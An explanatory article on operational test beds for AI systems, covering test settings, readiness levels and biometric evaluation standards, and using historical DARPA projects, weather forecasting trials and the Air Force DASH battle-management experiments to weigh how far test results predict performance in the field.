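# Operational test beds for AI systems: how they work and how well their results predict performance in the field

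## What is an operational test bed?

An operational test bed is a place where the intended users of an AI system try it on the kind of work they do, with real or realistic data and equipment, under conditions close to those of actual use. Armed forces, hospitals, weather services and road authorities use test beds to put research into practice and to catch faults that laboratory tests miss. In *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations*, Choong, Greene and colleagues (2026) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and Carnegie Mellon University write that AI systems often perform worse in real use than laboratory results suggest. They suspect that unrealistic test scenarios explain part of the gap. They concede that the most compelling examples are hard to cite, because practitioners present them at workshops but seldom publish them.

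### One system in five settings

A hypothetical image recogniser searches drone video for people lost on open moorland and marks each possible find on a screen for a rescue team. Its developers can test it in five settings, each of which gives them less control than the one before but lets them observe something new.

They will probably begin with a fixed dataset of several thousand aerial photographs in which annotators have outlined every person. The images, outlines and scoring stay the same on every run while the software changes, and the developers measure its error rate. Image recognition developed through tests like this. In the ImageNet challenge, a yearly contest from 2010 to 2017, the organisers withheld the labels of the test images and scored entries on their own server. *Definitions and Perspectives* (2023), a chapter of the US National Academies' report on testing AI for the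 Air Force, gives the results. The winning program of 2012 failed to put the right label among its five best guesses for 15.3 per cent of images, more than ten points better than the runner-up. By 2015 a network had reached 4.94 per cent, just under the human error rate of 5.1 per cent. A score like this measures performance only on the photographs in the dataset, so if none of them shows a walker in a grey coat in drizzle, it gives no information about how well the software would find one.

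A simulator replaces the photographs with terrain, weather and camera motion that a computer generates as the drone moves. The developers set the physics and graphics, then vary conditions within them. If the recogniser also steers the drone, its choices change the next image, which cannot happen with stored photographs. The developers can run a thousand snowstorms in a night and know exactly where every simulated walker is. However, the simulator includes only the effects that its programmers built in. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) reports a judgement by the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) that simulation can add realism to early tests but is not yet ready for testing AI under mission conditions.

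On a test track or range, a real drone flies over closed ground where volunteers lie at surveyed positions. The testers choose the route, the time and the number of volunteers, but they don't control wind, glare or vibration. They can see faults anywhere between the lens and the screen, including those caused by dirt on the lens. However, the operators are usually engineers who already know what the system does poorly.

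In an operational test bed, ordinary members of the rescue team run a search from their own control room, with their own radios and maps, under time pressure and while other calls come in. The testers still set the software version, the volunteers' hiding places and the scoring, but the crew can trust the marks on the screen, ignore them or switch the recogniser off. The outcome they measure is how long the team takes to reach the volunteer with and without the recogniser.

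The last setting is monitored service, where the callouts are real. The rescue service may be able to hold little constant besides the software version. It can observe logs, finds, false alarms and when crews overrode the system. The log has no entry for a person whom the recogniser missed and nobody ever found. Performance may also drift as the ground, the season or the software changes, so the Department of Defense advises testers and users to keep measuring after fielding (putting the system into real service) and to agree on thresholds at which somebody must step in.

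### The parts of a test bed

A test bed is a standing facility, with instruments and agreed procedures, where testers can try systems repeatedly. It is operational if it reproduces the real working environment or sits inside it. Because the facility stays in place, testers can try this year's and next year's recognisers on the same moor with the same instruments and scoring, and the rescue service can compare the results. An operational test bed consists of an environment, users, data feeds, instruments, reference answers, scoring rules and safety limits.

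Most tests lack the operational environment and users. The Department of Defense reports that CDAO advises testers to judge the quality of training using representative service members and to avoid engineers, contractors and "golden" crews. CDAO also advises them to check whether users can still understand the system's output when their workload spikes. The data feeds should come from the sensors that the system will use in service, or at least closely resemble their output. If developers draw the training and test data from the same unrealistic source, the system will look effective in the test but fail outside it, and testers will not be able to detect the problem from the test result.

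Instruments record what the system received, what it produced and what the users then did. Testers find it hard to add these instruments late in development, so the department wants them to work with the designers early on to build the recording into the system.

Reference answers, or "ground truth", are the correct answers against which testers score the output. In a dataset they are labels, and on the moor they are the known positions of the volunteers. Reference answers can themselves be wrong. *Fundamental issues in biometric performance testing*, a 2010 conference paper by Wayman, Possolo and Mansfield, reports that NIST put the rate of labelling errors in government databases of fingerprints, faces and other biometrics at about one in a thousand. In one evaluation NIST refused to publish any error rate below that level. Labelling errors can also lower a strong program's score more than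 a weak one's. If a clerk has entered twins as one person, a weak program may agree with the faulty record, while a strong one will tell the twins apart and be marked wrong.

Scoring rules determine how testers judge a system from their observations, and a bad rule can ruin an otherwise sound test. The Department of Defense gives the hypothetical example of a chemical weapons detector. If the contract rewards only the probability of detecting an attack, the developers will train the detector to avoid misses regardless of false alarms, and it may raise so many that no unit can use it. A rescue team would have the same problem with a recogniser that marks every sheep.

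Safety limits define what the system may do during the trial and who can stop it. One technical safety limit is runtime assurance, in which a monitor switches control from the AI model to a simpler, more dependable program whenever the model's output looks untrustworthy. This protects participants, but testers must then also examine the monitor, the fallback program and the moment of switching.

Someone must first write down what the trial will test. Choong and colleagues want evaluators to publish their scenarios in full: the sector and use, the people who operate the system and those it affects indirectly, the outcomes they hope for, the harms they expect and the measures they will take. In a first exercise, they expanded six uses described by specialists in US financial services, such as drafting credit memos and supporting call-centre staff, into 107 scenarios. Language models drafted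 the scenarios, and people reviewed the drafts at each of three stages. Choong and colleagues say it is still an open question how similar two scenarios must be before their results can be compared.

### What a test bed is not

Operational test beds are easily confused with several related things. A benchmark, which a test bed may include, is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, usually without users or an operating environment. A demonstration shows that a system can work, but its sponsors typically choose the occasion and don't have to count the failures. A pilot is a limited first use in real service, after which the organisation decides whether to expand. It can produce good evidence if someone measures what happens and knows the right answers, but many pilots have neither the measurements nor the answers. A regulatory sandbox is a legal arrangement in which a regulator supervises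 a firm's trial of a new product and may clarify or relax certain rules during the trial. It doesn't have to include any measuring instruments. Computing facilities where researchers try out new AI chips are also called "AI testbeds", but they are not operational test beds.

### Developmental and operational testing

Armed forces divide testing into two kinds, developmental and operational. In developmental testing, engineers look for faults during design and check that the system meets its technical specification. In operational testing, typical users work with the system in realistic conditions, and testers assess whether it helps those users do their job. *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (National Academies, 2023; DAF is the Department of the Air Force) describes how the US Air Force has traditionally kept the two apart. An aircraft that failed developmental testing went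 back to the designers. One that passed moved on to operational testing, and if it failed there, it returned to developmental testing. Once an aircraft had passed both, the Air Force cleared it for use and declared an "initial" and then, often several years later, a "full" operational capability, when testing and development were complete.

The Academies' committee concludes that this procedure served most Air Force weapons well for 70 years but fails for AI. The reason is that developers keep retraining AI models after fielding them. A fielded model will certainly meet conditions that its training data lacked. Its developers then collect examples of those conditions and retrain it, and somebody has to test the new version on both the old conditions and the new ones. This testing has no natural end, and the platform in the field has to record the data needed for the next round.

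Two years later the Department of Defense kept both names but let the activities overlap. It uses developmental testing to characterise performance and risk, and to inform the engineers and those who buy the system. Between the two kinds of testing, officials still hold a readiness review, which covers the developmental results, the remaining technical risks and the safety documents needed before service members may take part. With AI they will also want to know whether the system has shown behaviour that nobody predicted from its components, and whether operators can notice such behaviour and stop it promptly. CDAO goes further and uses "operational" for any testing under realistic mission conditions, from early development onwards. This sense fits a test bed best, and it describes the conditions of a test more than its timing.

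### Readiness levels

Research funders use a finer scale called technology readiness levels, which NASA engineers devised in the 1970s and defence ministries and the European Commission later adopted. It runs from level 1, where researchers have observed the basic principles, to level 9, where the finished system has worked in real use. Level 4 is validation in a laboratory. Level 6 requires a prototype that works in a "relevant" environment, one that reproduces the important features of the working environment. Level 7 requires it to work in an "operational" environment, which is either the real one or one that makes all the same demands. The recogniser reaches level 6 when it finds volunteers on the range, and level 7 when it does so for a rescue crew on the moor where the crew works. Operational test beds exist largely to move technologies from level 6 to level 7.

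The scale fits AI imperfectly, because engineers can judge whether a test environment is "relevant" only if they know which of its features are important. For an aircraft they mostly do. The Department of Defense points out that engineers know from physics to expect abrupt changes near the speed of sound, and know from research on people that two-way conversation suffers sharply once the delay approaches 200 milliseconds. For most machine-learning models, no theory predicts where performance will change abruptly. Such changes can occur in the middle of the ordinary operating range, and a small change in the input may be enough to trigger one. A level 6 result therefore supports weaker conclusions about such a model than about a wing or a radio. A level reached in one environment also may not hold in another. If a recogniser reaches level 9 on Scottish moorland, that is rather weak evidence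 that it will work in deserts.

### Repeatability against realism

The clearest account of what testers gain and lose between these settings comes from biometrics, the automatic recognition of people by traits such as face, fingerprint and voice. NIST introduced a three-level scheme in 1999, and four of its researchers described it in *An Introduction to Evaluating Biometric Systems* (Phillips, Martin and colleagues, 2000). A technology evaluation runs software on stored samples. A scenario evaluation tests complete systems in a mock-up of a type of use, such as admitting people to a secure room. An operational evaluation measures how a particular system performs at a particular site, such as the entrance to a specific building.

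Their example of a technology evaluation is FERET, a series of face recognition tests. In the 1996–97 round, research groups developed their programs on one set of images and then ran them on 3,816 others that the organisers had withheld. The easiest comparisons were between pictures taken on the same day under the same lamps, and the hardest were between pictures taken at least a year and a half apart. Lighting and elapsed time both had a marked effect on performance. A fixed dataset can therefore show whether programs are sensitive to a change in conditions, provided that the organisers thought to collect pictures that include it.

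Two international standards later fixed the terms. ISO/IEC (2007) covers technology and scenario evaluation, and ISO/IEC (2012) covers the operational kind. Taken together they give this comparison:

| | Technology evaluation | Scenario evaluation | Operational evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object of the test | Software, on stored samples | Complete system, in a simulated application | Complete system, in its real place with its real users |
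| Control over people and surroundings | None during the test; possibly some when the samples were recorded | Testers control or record both | Both vary as they do in normal use |
| Correct answers | Known, apart from labelling errors | Known, apart from lapses by observers | Generally unknown |
| Repeatability | Exact | Approximate | None in the strict sense |

Phillips and colleagues had written that nobody can repeat a scenario evaluation. The 2007 standard instead calls such an evaluation "quasi-repeatable" if the testers control the surroundings and the human factors. Stored samples also allow more comparisons than tests at a real door, where each person presents as only one person. With samples from N people, testers can compare everyone with everyone else, which gives on the order of N² comparisons and lets them measure very rare false matches.

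The row on correct answers covers the hardest problem in running an operational test bed. If a door refuses four people in a hundred, the count of refusals is the same whether they were employees wrongly shut out or strangers rightly shut out. The 2012 standard therefore separates the system rejection rate, which anyone can read off the log, from the false reject rate, which requires extra observation. Testers can run the system in an "evaluation mode" that records additional data, or send through a test crew whose identities they know. But if they give the crew special instructions, its results will differ from those of ordinary users.

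A second weakness of live operation is that it can be hard to isolate what affects performance. Sunlight and humidity may both affect a sensor, but a month of testing at a door may include too little of either, or the two may always occur together, making their effects impossible to separate. The standard therefore still includes technology and scenario tests even where a system is already running. Some organisations use all the levels in turn. According to the National Academies' *Biometric Recognition* (2010), Walt Disney World has tested technology for its park entrances in four stages, from the laboratory to operational evaluation.

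Biometric and military testers define operational testing somewhat differently. A military operational test usually takes place before fielding, with a scripted mission and people playing the enemy, and a biometrician might well call it a scenario evaluation. The term "operational test bed" covers both tests that reproduce the working environment and tests run inside it. Reproducing the environment gives testers more control and lets them know the correct answer in more cases, while testing inside it exposes the system to more conditions that nobody thought to reproduce.

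### Distribution shift and external validity

Distribution shift is a difference between the data or conditions developers used to build and test a system and those it encounters later. An example is a system built with summer photographs and then used for a search in winter. The National Academies say that each training sample should be a legitimate example of what the system will receive, and that the samples together should cover everything it might receive. They consider the second requirement much harder to meet, because data on rare events is difficult to collect and data on future events can only be simulated.

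External validity is the degree to which a result found in one setting holds in another. Distribution shift can reduce it. Test results can also be misleading if the test's users were unusually skilled or its scoring rule counted the wrong thing, even when the test images match those in the field.

Wayman and colleagues reproduce NIST results for four fingerprint programs on four government databases. One program did better on the first database than on the second, while another did worse, so nobody could have predicted even the direction of the effect from the change of database alone. They conclude that tests on simulated data cannot logically stand in for performance on large, unseen operational datasets. Their argument concerns what can be inferred from a test result alone, so test and field results could still agree in practice. Finding out whether they do requires running the same systems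 in both settings and comparing the results.

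## How do test beds bring research into use?

A published method is usually a program that worked on its authors' own data and computers while they were on hand to fix it. A working service has to run every day on data that arrive late or contain errors. It must also exchange information with older systems and make sense to people who are busy with something else. Somebody has to pay for its upkeep after the research money runs out.

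An operational test bed gives research groups four things they seldom have. The first is access to operational data that the owner cannot release because they are secret, private or commercially sensitive. The researchers bring their program to the data instead. The second is real users, who ask questions the developers didn't think of. The third is the equipment the system must work with, including databases and communication links older than the research. The fourth is a sponsoring organisation with the authority and budget to adopt the system if it works.

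Findings from test beds also change the research. *Out of the Laboratory*, by Weischedel, Walker and colleagues at the research firm Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), describes how this happened with IRUS, a program that turned typed English questions into database queries. BBN had developed IRUS over several years, and university and industrial laboratories had used it, but nobody had tried it thoroughly outside research. In the mid-1980s BBN adapted it for commanders at the US Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Hawaii, who got information from the fleet's computers through two operators on duty round the clock.

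IRUS's grammar needed very few changes, mostly for military forms such as "0600z" for a time of day, but the way it represented meaning needed many more. Officers would want to ask how many times a particular carrier had fallen to a given readiness rating in the past twelve months, and the program had no good way to represent events and count them over time. BBN replaced the representation with a more general one and substantially changed the component that interpreted sentences. It made these changes before the Navy's own evaluation, planned for spring 1986, so the task prompted them rather than a test result. For the following year, BBN planned research on a richer logic and gave high priority to sentences whose meaning was malformed. Weischedel and colleagues admit that the project's two goals seem to conflict at first, because the software had to be sturdy enough for daily operations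 and flexible enough to absorb new research.

### The Pacific Fleet command centre

IRUS belonged to Strategic Computing, a programme begun in 1983 by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research funder. The Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, which draws on an earlier history by Roland and Shiman, recounts a dispute at the start. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, wanted to advance the technology broadly and thought it foolish to promise particular systems. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, believed officials in Washington would pay only for things they could picture. Cooper won, and the programme promised a self-driving reconnaissance vehicle for the Army, a cockpit assistant for the Air Force and "battle management" software for the Navy.

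DARPA set up a test bed for the Navy's software at Pearl Harbor, in a room near the fleet's operational headquarters. The room received the same data as the headquarters, but engineers isolated it so that work there could not affect real operations. Experienced officers and technicians tried the software and told the developers what to change. The team installed the computers in 1985 and finished the test bed in March 1986. In June it added the first of five planned expert systems, which are programs that apply rules drawn from human specialists. It had demonstrated this first system to DARPA and Navy leaders by the end of August.

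Texas Instruments built the program, the Force Requirements Expert System (FRESH), to help the staff schedule ships. If a cruiser broke down, FRESH could rank the possible replacements and list the commitments each would miss. According to the Good Science Project, by 1987 the fleet's software could cut tasks from fifteen hours to as little as 90 minutes, and the first expert system quickly went into operation. The history describes the project as a clear success, partly because the results came from live data in the customer's building.

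Sherwood (1988), a naval officer who studied FRESH on site, gives a more mixed account in *System Input/Output Changes Required to Export the Force Requirements Expert System (FRESH)*. Sherwood also watched it do in minutes what had taken the staff several hours. It worked best on "what if" questions about replacing ships. But Sherwood calls its real-time operational uses "very limited" as of March 1988. Day to day, it was mainly used to list ships whose readiness had fallen below a threshold, but the list did not give the reason, so the staff had to look for it. For long-range schedules, the staff first had to prepare quarterly schedules by hand, which could take weeks or months.

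Most of the problems came from the data. The database contained duplicates, errors and empty fields. A Navy laboratory had filled in each ship's equipment by copying the records for the first ship of its class, although the Navy's parts centre believed that, five years after construction of a class began, at most half of the lead ship's equipment was common to the later ships. One data link omitted the ships' weapon loads, so somebody had to extract them from reports and load them from tape twice a week. When FRESH gave a wrong answer, the developers struggled to tell whether the program or the database was at fault, which nearly doubled the time they needed to fix a problem.

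The saving in hours is real, but it doesn't show how often FRESH recommended the right ship. With half-wrong equipment records, it could have quickly recommended an unsuitable one. The test bed was still useful because it revealed how poor the Navy's records were, which researchers working on tidy invented data would not have discovered.

Sherwood mainly asked what it would take to move FRESH to the Atlantic Fleet, whose staff could spend a full working day or longer finding a replacement for a disabled ship. FRESH had been shaped by one headquarters and needed more development to fit another, even within the same navy. Its inputs were standard Navy reports and could stay the same, but its outputs had to change. The Atlantic commander also led NATO forces and wanted allied ships in the database, with a way to include or exclude each country. The staff wanted finer maps for the Mediterranean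 and automatic delivery of new schedules to the ships. Sherwood personally estimated that the work would take at least nine months and at least 27 person-months, because Texas Instruments would not quote a price without a contract.

Strategic Computing's other two applications did worse. The Army saw no pressing need for a robotic vehicle and would not help to fund its early development. The vehicle became one of the programme's biggest disappointments, at least in the short term. The cockpit assistant had an enthusiastic sponsor in the Air Force, and its contractors paid half of the development costs. In a simulated cockpit in March 1988, it advised the pilot on evasive action and dealt with a stuck fuel valve, but it took 180 minutes to process a 30-minute flight. The project faded around 1991, when the software still could not recognise certain manoeuvres or predict where they would lead.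 The Navy's test bed may explain its better result, but the Navy also had an easier problem, because a scheduler at a desk can wait a few minutes for an answer, unlike a fighter pilot. Three projects are too few to separate the two explanations.

### DART and the Gulf crisis

DARPA turned next to military transport. To send a force overseas, American planners build a large database of the units and supplies to move, then run simulations to see whether available ships and aircraft can carry them in time. Berliner, Thacker and McCormack (1992) write in *Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) Final Functional Description* that creating or changing such a database often took longer than the crisis it was meant for. They blame slow development and procurement in the Department of Defense. Military planners knew, and resented, that companies and universities already had graphical workstations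 and modern databases.

DARPA conceived DART as a test bed for new planning ideas, with no single fixed set of requirements. According to BBN's *The Common Prototyping Environment* (1997), a workshop in December 1989 identified the research problems, and work on DART began early in 1990. The team installed supporting software at US Transportation Command in May, showed how DART would work on 25 July and 3 August, and installed a first version between 13 and 17 August. Iraq had invaded Kuwait on 2 August, and the project then switched to supporting Desert Shield, the movement of American forces to the Gulf.

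That autumn the command's staff wrote down their requirements while the developers were already writing the code. The concept of operations is dated 30 October and the functional specification 10 November. The test plan and the test report are both dated 16 November, so the paperwork was probably completed after the testing. Staff at Transportation Command and European Command used the product that winter. From February 1991 users could file incident reports and propose changes, and the managers held a dozen progress reviews between January and October.

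BBN writes that the DART workstations were "credited with" cutting routine plan analysis from three days to one, which leaves open who measured the change and how. Berliner and colleagues report a larger reduction, from days to minutes, in the time between running a simulation and changing the plan in response. The two figures describe different things, since planners do much else besides run simulations, and both come from the people who built DART. They are good evidence that planners under pressure found DART useful enough to keep using it, but weaker evidence of how much time it saved.

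The much larger claim that DART alone more than repaid everything DARPA had spent on AI over thirty years has persisted ever since. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig repeat it in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* and attribute it to DARPA, whose spending it justifies. Checking it would require DARPA's total spending on AI, the money that DART saved, and the share of that saving due to AI. The developers give their own figures in days and minutes, not dollars. The share due to AI is the most doubtful of the three quantities. Berliner and colleagues list the technologies that planners lacked as workstations, open system standards, graphical interfaces and software that runs on the planner's own machine, none of which is AI. DART also incorporated RAPIDSIM, a transport simulation that planners already had. Much of the benefit may have come from giving planners ordinary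 modern computers several years before the procurement system would have done. Without an account of the costs and savings, the claim cannot be treated as a finding.

DART was the first product of the ARPA/Rome planning initiative, a broader effort by DARPA (called ARPA for part of this period) and the Air Force's Rome Laboratory. The initiative had three tiers. University groups worked on basic methods, industrial laboratories combined the methods into larger systems, and a third tier turned the best of these into prototypes for a military sponsor. BBN and another contractor, ISX, collected realistic planning problems and data, cleaned them up and put them in a shared repository, which grew to well over 300 items. In May 1993 they released a test bed that let planning programs at laboratories across the country exchange plans in a common language. Experimenters could attach software meters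 to each program and compare two that did the same job.

This test bed used data from the repository, and its users were the research laboratories themselves, so it lacked the live data and working planners that DART had in 1990. It solved the earlier problem of getting university researchers to work on military planning at all, by sparing each group from having to collect the data and learn the subject alone.

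### Weather forecasting

The US National Weather Service routinely runs this kind of trial. Its best-known test bed is the Hazardous Weather Testbed in Norman, Oklahoma, where government storm researchers and national severe-weather forecasters work in the same building. For several weeks every spring, forecasters and researchers prepare experimental forecasts of each day's storms there, using new tools alongside the current ones. The next day they compare the forecasts with radar records and reports of hail, wind and tornadoes. In related sessions, forecasters from local offices practise issuing warnings with experimental products, but these warnings do not go to the public.

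The arrangement has two advantages over the Navy's. First, the organisers can score a forecast within hours, once the actual weather is known, whereas nobody could easily establish which ship the Pacific Fleet ought to have sent. Second, the sponsor is also the user, so the forecasters who try a tool belong to the organisation that will decide whether to run it.

AI weather models now go through the same institution. They learn from decades of past weather how the atmosphere is likely to change, while conventional models calculate the change from the equations of physics. In December 2025 the weather service's parent agency, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), put a group of global AI models into operation alongside its conventional ones. NOAA started with Google DeepMind's GraphCast model and trained it further on NOAA data. It reported that the resulting model predicted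 the tracks of tropical cyclones better at longer range but their intensity worse, which is a good reason to run both kinds of model.

Comparisons like these score a model's output against the weather that followed, so they can't show whether a forecaster who sees the AI output beside the usual guidance will issue better or earlier warnings. The organisers of the trials in Norman can test this if they record what forecasters decide with and without the new tool.

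### The argument for letting outsiders in

Most researchers have no easy access to an operational site such as a fleet headquarters or forecast office. The US National Science and Technology Council makes the case for giving them access in its *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023). Federal agencies hold large amounts of unusual data, much of which they cannot give to outsiders. The council therefore wants agencies to set up secured test beds where academic and industrial researchers can work on the data without removing it. It adds that outsiders often have no way to test private companies' systems, and that some tests, especially of very large models, cost too much for any one institution.

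It also argues that developers usually report accuracy, while an organisation that buys AI to plan repairs cares more about how long repairs take and how many of its machines are available. Researchers can compute accuracy from a file, but they can measure availability only in a workshop that uses the system.

*Final Report of the 2024 NSF Workshop on Envisioning National Resources* (Gil and Jha, 2024) reports similar needs from the researchers' side. The National Science Foundation, which paid for the workshop, also funds civilian test beds through grants. Participants said that sensitive data are very hard to share between institutions, which severely limits research on real problems, and that academics choose topics to suit the resources they can get. They listed test beds and real-world environments among their priorities. Both documents make a plausible case, but it comes from officials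 who plan research and scientists who would use the facilities. The case is based on need and doesn't include a comparison between researchers who had access and similar ones who did not.

The Navy's experience suggests how much a lack of access can slow research. Carnegie Mellon University was helping to build a version of the battle management software for individual ships, but most of its researchers had no security clearance, and some didn't want one. They asked the Navy what realistic data would look like, invented some, and handed over a new version of the software twice a year to find out how it worked. The Good Science Project judges that this went well enough, but the researchers waited months for feedback that a cleared colleague at Pearl Harbor could have had the same day.

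### Between military and civilian research

Methods pass fairly easily between military and civilian work. Speech recognition in the 1980s relied on hidden Markov models, a statistical technique for inferring a hidden sequence, such as words, from a noisy signal. Mathematicians at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a military research centre, helped develop the technique. Jim Baker used it in a speech recogniser at Carnegie Mellon, and DARPA's contractors later built on such work for the armed forces.

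Simulators can also be shared if someone makes a version that outsiders may use. BBN and Carnegie Mellon wrote a research program whose results closely matched those of RAPIDSIM, the simulation inside DART. Scientists in the planning initiative then used the new program to develop scheduling methods. The Navy sent staff to Carnegie Mellon for long stays because people can pass on knowledge that documents leave out. Test sites are the hardest to share because they cannot be moved, although armed forces have begun to open some ranges to companies.

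The US Army Research Laboratory has tried to overcome the problem of distance by linking test beds at many sites over a network. The trade publication Defense Advancement reports the developers' own estimate that bringing an academic result to an Army field experiment now takes days or hours, down from weeks or months. The estimate does not include the time needed to get the result to a unit that uses it.

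Ownership can block researchers' access as effectively as secrecy. The cover of the DART description restricts distribution to US government organisations because the document contains proprietary information, and a second notice states that breaking export law carries severe criminal penalties. The document describes transport planning software, but a university group that wanted to improve on DART could not simply have asked for a copy. Civilian firms also impose limits. Gil and Jha note that academics who work with large companies get access to powerful computers but can't always publish their findings.

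Academic researchers and military users also want different things. Gil and Jha describe academic AI as a stream of conference deadlines, for which groups must run experiments continuously. FRESH received new software every 45 to 90 days, and in 1988 it most needed a corrected database. That was essential to the fleet, but a conference would be unlikely to accept a paper about it. Military staff also keep moving to new posts during a project, as Sherwood points out, so the officer who explained the requirements may be gone by the time the software meets them.

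### How often does the research reach service?

There is little evidence on how often systems tried in test beds enter use. Histories tend to cover systems that somebody used, so they may overstate how productive test beds are. BBN's overview of the ARPA/Rome initiative describes four main demonstrations and mentions use in a real operation for only one, DART. That proportion can't be treated as an adoption rate, because the initiative also paid for dozens of researchers whose work fed into the demonstrations or went nowhere, and some ideas may have entered service later under other names. Calculating an adoption rate would require a list of every system that entered a test bed, including the failures, and a check some years later on which ones people still used.

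It would also need a definition of adoption, because accounts of the same system can differ. According to the Good Science Project's history, FRESH was monitoring ships in the Pacific by 1987. In a thesis a year later, Sherwood described it as a promising prototype that produced a daily list without the reasons.

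## How do armed forces test AI under operational conditions?

The Pacific Fleet's staff could time FRESH but had no easy way to tell whether it had picked the right ship. The US Air Force has measured both planning time and the number of bad plans in Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of experiments on planning software that began in 2025. The series has led to headlines about AI outperforming officers. Armed forces also test AI in large field exercises, on ranges with radio jamming, in combat and, as DARPA (2026) reports, in F-16 fighters converted into flying test beds.

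### How DASH works

DASH takes place in downtown Las Vegas, in an unclassified building belonging to the 805th Combat Training Squadron, also known as the Shadow Operations Center-Nellis. Companies and allied officers can get in easily because the building is outside the air base, according to SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*. The organisers work on the Advanced Battle Management System, an effort to connect the Air Force and the Space Force for joint operations. Scientists from the Air Force Research Laboratory record how the crews perform and how hard they have to work.

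The users are mainly air battle managers, who direct aircraft and assign them to threats. The organisers have mapped this work as more than 50 decision points, and each two-week sprint covers one function. The first sprint, in April 2025, covered recognising which actions are possible and permissible against an object such as a target. ExecutiveGov (2025) quotes the team's leader at the time as saying that the machines had cut decision time dramatically and improved the decisions. The second sprint covered choosing a weapon for a known target. The third covered complete "courses of action", which also include routes, timing, fuel and supporting aircraft.

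Six companies and one military software team took part in the second sprint. Their developers first watched crews work without AI, then built tools and tried them with the crews. In the final demonstrations, the organisers compared crews working alone with crews using the tools on speed and on the number and quality of their options.

The crews and time pressure in DASH are realistic, but the data are not. The crews normally work on classified networks, where getting new software approved might take months, so the organisers use unclassified approximations of the data. Biometricians would call this kind of test a scenario evaluation.

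### DASH 2: eight seconds against sixteen minutes

The second sprint took place in July 2025. Major General Robert Claude, who represents the Space Force on the organising team, told reporters that an algorithm took roughly eight seconds to produce ten options, while the operators took 16 minutes to produce three. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) converts these figures into rates of 1.25 options a second for the machine and one every 5.3 minutes for the humans, which makes the machine 400 times faster. For the first sprint, the Air Force had claimed a sevenfold gain.

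The Department of War's official release, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, says instead that the machines generated 30 times more options than human-only teams (the Department of War is the administration's name for the Department of Defense). It also says that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. These numbers are hard to reconcile. Ten options against three is a ratio of 3.3, and 6,000 an hour against Claude's figure for humans of about 11 an hour is a ratio of more than 500. The release doesn't explain how the Air Force arrived at 30.

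The accounts also differ on the quality of the software's recommendations. According to the release, the software was about as accurate as the humans. Claude said that the machine's options "weren't necessarily completely viable". The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* includes an example from Claude, an infrared-guided weapon proposed for a cloudy day. Both statements can be true if the crews also made mistakes. In one case described in the release, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90, but the release gives no percentage for the crews.

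At 70 per cent, three of every ten options are bad, and someone has to find them. Breaking Defense points out that subtle errors are harder to catch than absurd ones and take more expertise to correct. If an officer needed one minute to check each option, ten options would take about ten minutes instead of eight seconds. That is still better than 16 minutes for three, but it is about five times faster per option rather than 400. Checking 300 options per problem would take five hours, which is not feasible.

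Major General Luke Cropsey, who manages the Air Force's command-and-control programmes, seemed to address this difficulty at a conference that September. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* reports that he advised giving AI narrow tasks at first, so that operators know roughly what the answer should look like and can check it.

Claude blamed the errors on the two-week schedule, which he said left no time to build in checks. That explanation is reasonable for an experiment, and one purpose of a test bed is to find such faults early. But it also means DASH 2 measured what companies can write in two weeks, which may be a poor guide to the software the Air Force would eventually buy.

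### DASH 3: 97 per cent against 48

The third sprint, in September 2025, added Canadian and British operators and produced the most widely quoted result. The crews and the tools had to plan airstrikes, reroute aircraft from a damaged base, investigate an odd electromagnetic signal and protect a disabled Navy vessel. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), the official account, reports that the tools produced courses of action in under a minute and that 97 per cent of those from the best tools were viable and tactically valid. Humans typically took around 19 minutes, and only 48 per cent of their options met the same standard.

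This compares the best machine performance with the typical human one. Seven teams took part, and the highest of seven scores usually overstates how good the winner is, because luck helps decide which team wins. If all seven tools had a true rate of 85 per cent and the judges scored 20 plans from each, the best score would be about 95 per cent on average. Henley doesn't report the other tools' scores or the number of plans, so it's impossible to tell how much luck added to the winning score of 97 per cent. Luck alone can't account for a gap of 49 points, but a fair comparison would set the median tool against the median crew, or the best tool against the best crew.

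The human score of 48 per cent is probably well below what a working staff would achieve on the problems it knows. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the organising team, gave most of the reasons in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately took the operators outside their normal training and gave them an hour for problems that involved space, cyber and naval forces as well as aircraft. Most of the participants knew only air operations. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare, whereas a real headquarters would have a specialist to ask.

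Both sides received about 20 pages of briefing, including spreadsheets that listed missiles and jammers with their chances of success. Unlike the best tools, people forgot or misremembered parts of it under pressure. But the company whose tool reached 97 per cent had reformatted all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its program could use. The time of under a minute evidently excludes this work. FRESH needed similar work every week, and a unit that adopted one of the new tools would need people to do it.

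Nobody flies a hypothetical battle plan, so it can't be checked against what happened, as a hail forecast can be the next day. "Viable" therefore means that the Air Force's evaluators judged the plan viable. Evaluators who know which plans came from a machine may score them more generously or more harshly. Henley doesn't mention whether the organisers hid the source. They could easily have done so by putting all the plans into one format and sending them to planners from another command.

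No outsider has checked the scores. The squadron organised the sprints, and its own veteran operators designed the scenarios, at least in the July 2026 sprint. It also entered its own software team in both DASH 2 and DASH 3. The published results come from the Air Force's public affairs staff. None of this suggests that anyone cheated, and Ohlund volunteered the caveats that weaken the headline result.

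Claude's example of an error in DASH 2 involved weather, but the DASH 3 simulation could not fully include weather, so staff introduced it by hand, for instance by announcing that an airfield had closed. A tool could therefore score 97 per cent even if it could not identify which weapons work through cloud. The two sprints also set different tasks, so the higher score in DASH 3 is not evidence that the tools improved.

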